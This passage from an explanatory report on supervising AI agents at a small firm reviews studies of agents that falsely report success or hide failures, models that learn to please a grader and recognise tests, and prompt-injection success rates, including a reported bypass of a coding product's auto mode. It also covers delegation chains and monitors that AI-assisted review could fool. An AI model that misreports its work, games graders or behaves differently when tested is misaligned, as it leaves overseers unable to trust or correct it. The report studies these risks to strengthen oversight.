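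This monitoring is also workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues caution that an employer could collect the data to support supervisors and later use it to judge their performance. That would be unfair to someone who missed errors because of a bad prompt or an impossible workload. It would also undermine the tests, because a bookkeeper who fears being disciplined for missing an error has good reason to refuse anything doubtful. Mitchell and colleagues propose responding to missed tests with a break, a change of task or retraining.

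A firm could agree in writing on what data it records, who sees the data and when the data is deleted, and rule out using the results to decide pay or discipline. It doesn't need gaze or heart-rate data, which intrude the most and reveal little. Larger companies can report results for a whole team, but in a firm with one bookkeeper, every result is about that person. The bookkeeper should therefore see the results first and have a say in what changes.

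## Research questions about the risks of more capable agents

A firm can test how well its bookkeeper supervises its current agent. Its next agent may work faster, write more persuasive reports and deal with other firms' agents, and there is much less evidence about how to supervise that one.

### Twelve communication problems

Some of the open questions come from *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024), which lists twelve things that users and agents struggle to make clear to each other. The list draws on the researchers' experience of building agents and on earlier research into common ground. The table groups the twelve by who has to inform whom, and its last column gives a rough judgement of the evidence since 2024.

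| Direction | Question | Evidence since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| User to agent | What should the agent achieve? | Good: tests of guessing, clarifying questions and joint plans |
| User to agent | Which preferences should it respect? | Some: tests with missing constraints, Yan's standing rules |
| User to agent | What should it do differently next time? | Thin: proposals to learn from past approvals |
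| Agent to user | What can the agent do? | Thin: tests of what permission settings really allow |
| Agent to user | What is it about to do? | Good: experiments on plans and approval prompts |
| Agent to user | What is it doing now? | Some: small trials of live displays |
| Agent to user | Did it cause side effects? | Some: reports of damaged files, and tools not yet tried on people |
| Agent to user | Did it achieve the goal? | Good on false reports, weaker on how people spot them |
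| Both | How can the user verify its behaviour? | Some: trace studies with 12 people each |
| Both | How can it behave consistently? | Thin: repeated verdicts from an automated reviewer |
| Both | How much detail should it give? | Some: comparisons of prompts and summaries |
| Both | Which past interactions should it consider? | Thin: incidents such as Yue's deleted emails |

The best-studied questions come up within a single task, so researchers can study them in an hour-long experiment. Most of the neglected ones come up over weeks or months of use. For example, Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to chart a public dataset about leaves, and it plotted simulated data because the tool that ran its code had no internet access. ChatGPT could browse the web in other circumstances, so even a user who knew that could have been misled. To study such problems, researchers could follow bookkeepers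 and their agents for six months and check, among other things, whether an agent still follows a correction it received five months earlier.

Bansal and colleagues deliberately left safety problems off their list. They focused mainly on misunderstandings between a user and the agents working for that user. Clearer communication can reduce these misunderstandings, but it helps less when an agent's reports are misleading, when an outsider writes part of what the agent reads, when another firm's agent does the work, or when there is too much work for anyone to review.

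### Agents that hide their failures

Supervisors who don't have time to read the log rely on the agent's own report. If the agent reports success when it has failed, they may approve the work and discover the failure much later. A more capable agent could make this worse, because it does longer tasks, which give it more to leave out of the report, and it may be better at predicting what a supervisor won't check.

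Misleading reports are already common. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 agents simple reading, writing and searching tasks in environments that obstructed the work. All 11 often hid failures or claimed to have done things they hadn't. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents didn't open every file they were supposed to read in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents were also more likely to miss planted defects in runs with misleading reports than in runs where they opened every file.

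When coding agents make false or unsupported claims about their work, they most often say that it is finished or working. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 such claims from agents' work reports into four categories. Overstated success made up 69.3%, and the rest were misreported observations, evidence credited to the wrong source and faulty technical explanations. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed a database's setup, but the routine it wrote threw away every command it was supposed to run.

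None of this proves that agents intend to mislead. An agent may end with a confident claim because finished work usually ends that way. The immediate harm is the same whether or not the agent intends to mislead, but the remedy may differ. Software that compares reports with logs should catch careless claims, but it would be less dependable against an agent that had learned which claims the software checks.

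Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting tests for the agent as well as for its supervisor. For example, a tester could ask the agent to summarize a deliberately deleted file and see whether it admits that it can't. A firm could do this today at little cost. A pass would be weak evidence if the agent recognized the test, so the file should seem to have gone missing by accident.

### When approvals become training data

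Developers often train language models on people's ratings and judge agents partly by how users respond to their work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this could create a feedback loop. A tired supervisor approves whatever reads smoothly. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Such reports discourage careful review and make the next round of approvals even less reliable, whether or not any developer intends this.

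A simple calculation shows when the loop would start. Suppose an agent has failed at a task. Let d be the chance that the supervisor detects a false claim of success, and h the chance that the supervisor gives a good rating to an honest report of failure. If every undetected false claim gets a good rating, training favours lying when

1 − d > h

If supervisors rate honest failures well 30% of the time, they must detect over 70% of false claims to keep those claims from getting more good ratings than honest failures. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and although that was a different task, 70% looks like a lot to ask of a tired person. It may be easier to get supervisors to rate honest failures well more often. If they did so 90% of the time, they would need to detect only a little over 10% of false claims. A bookkeeper who gives an honest "I couldn't find the invoice"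 a thumbs down out of annoyance raises the share of false claims that supervisors need to detect.

Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and haven't measured it. The closest evidence concerns an automated grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run. The run included no safety training and used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training strengthens whatever scores well. The researchers wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what users and developers want or what it believes the grader rewards. Watching the model can't show which it has learned as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

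Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies coding tasks that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. If the instructions had stated the grader's preference instead, the model might have disbelieved them or realized it was being tested.

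| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version responded far more strongly than the early version to what it believed the grader would reward. It also broke fewer promises than the early version when it believed honesty would be rewarded. A test that obviously graded honesty could therefore have made the late version look more honest.

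The swapped documents set the grader's preferences against somebody else's because a model told only that the grader likes a certain coding style might adopt it on the assumption that users like it too. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified whom each version had learned to please. Across 14 coding evaluations, o3 also sided more with the grader on harmless matters of style as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

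These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that people used. The results also apply only to the kinds of coding task tested, and the researchers can't rule out that something else in the documents favoured one side. Still, Højmark and colleagues define a grader broadly enough to include a monitor that checks a model in use. An agent that treated the bookkeeper's approval as its score would have reason to make its work look right whether or not it was.

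Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers compare approvals with independent measures of how well people were supervising. They also propose tracking whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its supervisor tires. Neither proposal would show whether training on tired supervisors' approvals causes the problem. To test this, researchers could train copies of one agent on approvals from rested supervisors, from tired supervisors and from experts who had checked the outcome. They would then give each copy impossible tasks and count the false reports of success. If training on approvals from tired supervisors raised the rate from 20% to 30%, about 300 tasks per copy would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same data can produce different results.

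### Outsiders who write what the agent reads

Prompt injection becomes more dangerous as agents read more and have authority to do more. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which all 13 models tested were vulnerable, with 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeding. It also warns that users who see only the final answer may not notice an attack. Even a 0.5% success rate leaves an agent poorly protected, because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, about 140 of them would give the attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once.

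Some newer products have done much better. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI on 72 scenarios, running each ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published the results when it made auto mode the default.

| Product and setting | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
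|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code, permission checks off | Latest Claude models, on average | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, full access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

Anthropic paid for this comparison with its main rival, so it had an interest in the result. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and refined them against an older Claude model, which if anything should have made them harder for Claude. But it connected both products to the browser with its own software, so the test left out safeguards built into the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

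The results are better evidence about the models than about auto mode, because auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. If three Claude models each faced all 720 attempts with permission checks off, a 0.09% success rate means two successes in 2,160. Codex's reviewer had more to stop, and successful attempts fell from about 137 to 42 out of 720.

The true success rate could also be above zero even though all 720 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, Anthropic could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario probably resemble each other, and counting each of the 72 scenarios only once raises the limit to about 4%. Neither limit covers an attacker who studies the product and adapts. In September, Willison reported that security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way past auto mode, which Rehberger said worked about 80% of the time.

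Having agents ask the user questions, a common remedy for poor supervision, may make this risk worse. According to Scale AI's *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer*, agents that pass current security tests become more vulnerable when they ask the user a question. For several models, attacks succeeded ten times as often. The study covered 728 combinations of task and attack in office work, messaging, travel and banking. Developers can't just ban questions, because an agent that never asks will often guess wrong. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway accepts an approval only from a key that the agent can't reach. A similar rule for answers might help, but researchers would need to test it.

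Until agents resist injection more reliably, a firm's best protection is still to restrict what a hijacked agent could do, with narrow credentials and spending caps. An independent body could measure how much protection the products themselves offer by paying for repeated tests of current versions, with each company's own safeguards switched on and attackers free to adapt. It should also count how often each product blocks legitimate work, and test whether supervisors notice attacks the software missed. For example, a bookkeeper could review 20 finished tasks, a few of them hijacked, and say which ones had gone wrong.

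### Agents that delegate to other firms' agents

Suppose the accounts agent needs to confirm Hartley Paper's new bank details. It asks Hartley's sales agent, which passes the question to an agent at the company that does Hartley's bookkeeping. That agent replies that the details are correct. Three organizations have now taken part in a decision about one payment, but the bookkeeper sees only the log entry "Supplier confirmed change."

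Nobody can see the whole chain, because the firm's log contains only the question and the answer, and two other companies hold the records of the steps in between. Even if all three shared their records, there could be gaps. If each company kept a usable record of its part in 90% of such exchanges, and the gaps were independent, investigators could fully reconstruct only about 73% of the exchanges (0.9³).

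Nobody can easily stop the whole chain, either. The bookkeeper's stop button works on the firm's own agent, but the other two may keep running. Suppose each company could halt its agent in 35 seconds, as OpenAI says it can with its own research jobs, and then passed the order along. The third agent would run for another 105 seconds and, at one step every five seconds, take 21 more steps. The delay could be longer in practice, because the order might have to wait until somebody at Hartley reads an email.

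Responsibility is just as unclear. If the payment goes to a fraudster, the firm can say that the supplier confirmed the details, Hartley can say that its bookkeeping company did, and that company can say that its agent was never meant to approve bank details. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition would be hard to meet, because even if each company has someone who understands and accepts responsibility for its own agent, there might be nobody who does so for all three. Contracts could settle who pays for a loss, but they wouldn't give anyone the understanding needed to prevent it.

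The evidence on this risk is thin and consists mostly of designs and arguments. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a way to control delegation within one application. The application's developers write a specification that lists the agents, tools, data sources and points where a person must decide, and states what each agent may do. When one agent delegates to another, the request passes through a layer of software called an agent mesh, which checks it against the specification and records it. A separate program, the orchestrator, coordinates the work and controls whether the application may add or connect agents while it is running. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype of the main parts.

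This could give one firm a record of everything its own agents ask each other to do, and a place to stop them without relying on their cooperation. But somebody has to write the specification and run the mesh. The firm doesn't control Hartley's agents, so the mesh would record the question going out and the answer coming back, and little of what happens in between. Some safety researchers suggest that whoever runs the coordinating software should be responsible for overseeing the whole chain, but in this example no single company runs it.

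Developers have started to give agents identity credentials, which let a company check whose agent is contacting it. They have made less progress on detecting and correcting harmful behaviour between companies. One possible next step is to attach a record to each request. The record could name the person who started the task, list what the receiving agent may do, set an expiry time for the permission and give an address for stop orders. A company could pass on some or all of the permissions it had received, but no others. The accounts agent's request might then allow Hartley to look up bank details but not to change them. Companies may resist because such a record would reveal their suppliers and subcontractors.

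Researchers could test this with drills. In each one, several companies would connect copies of their agents in a sandbox, and a tester would plant one false confirmation somewhere in the chain. The supervisors would have to find its source, stop all related work and restore the accounts. Only half of the drills would use the shared record. The researchers would measure how many steps the supervisors traced and how long the last agent kept running. Lawyers who hadn't seen the drills could then use the companies' records to decide who was responsible. If the lawyers disagreed as often with the shared record as without it, the record might help supervisors trace errors and stop agents but not help anyone decide who was responsible.

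### More work than people can review

The accounts agent takes 200 actions a day. If a later version took 20,000, a bookkeeper who spent 33 seconds on each would need more than 180 hours to review one day's work. The bookkeeper would have to rely on samples, summaries or another AI system.

Checking a random sample of 300 actions would take less than three hours. If 1% of the agent's actions were bad, the sample would have a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. The firm could therefore use samples to estimate roughly how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes. But a sample would probably miss a rare disaster, because a single fraudulent payment among the 20,000 actions would have only a 1.5% chance of being included. The firm would still have to check every large payment and every change of bank details. It should also draw the sample after the agent has acted, so that the agent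 can't know which actions will be checked.

A summary of the whole day has to leave most of it out. If the agent writes the summary, the bookkeeper is relying on the kind of report that often overstates success. A separate model could write it from the raw log, but the bookkeeper would then depend on that model.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people, or weaker AI systems, supervise stronger ones. The automated reviewers in coding products are a simple example. In a more ambitious method, two models debate whether an action was right and a person judges the debate. This could help when the person lacks the expertise to find a flaw but can recognize it once a model points it out. Palod and colleagues' experiment is only weak evidence for this approach, since the benefit of showing people both sides could be due to chance.

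The harder problem is knowing whether the AI assistance was sound. Suppose an assistant reads all 20,000 actions, flags 200 and clears the other 19,800. The bookkeeper checks a random 300 of the cleared actions and finds nothing wrong. The bookkeeper can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the cleared actions are bad, but that could still mean almost 200 bad actions a day. Ten days of clean samples would lower the limit to about 20 a day, as long as neither the agent nor the assistant changed. Both limits assume that the bookkeeper recognizes every bad action in the samples.

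The assistant may also make the same mistakes as the agent, or accept the agent's claims as true. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges can rely on superficial signs of success, such as confident closing language. Planted errors would help measure these failures, but they may work less well on AI systems than on people. Højmark and colleagues describe models that recognized an evaluation as a test and chose their answers accordingly. An assistant that did the same could catch every planted error and still miss real ones.

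Safety researchers from universities, companies and government institutes broadly agree that verifying AI overseers is a priority. One reason is that AI developers already use AI to oversee some of their own systems, and their staff may find it hard to tell how well this works. The researchers also want tests that models can't distinguish from real work. They warn that a developer could use scalable oversight to justify building systems that people can't check by other means.

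Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that better training will make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that people prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less sceptical. Training on people's preferences could therefore strengthen the habits that supervisors need to catch. This is a good argument against dropping oversight now. It doesn't rule out giving a future agent more independence, but the evidence for doing so would have to come from something other than users' approval.

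A fair comparison of samples, summaries and AI assistance would give supervisors the same amount of time with each. Researchers would plant errors in a long record of an agent's work, most of them minor and a few very serious. They would choose errors that experts had confirmed but that supervisors probably couldn't find alone, because people will be in that position with more capable agents. They would secretly give some supervisors an AI assistant that overlooks a certain kind of fraud. The main results would be how many serious errors each group missed and how many supervisors with the faulty assistant noticed something was wrong with it.
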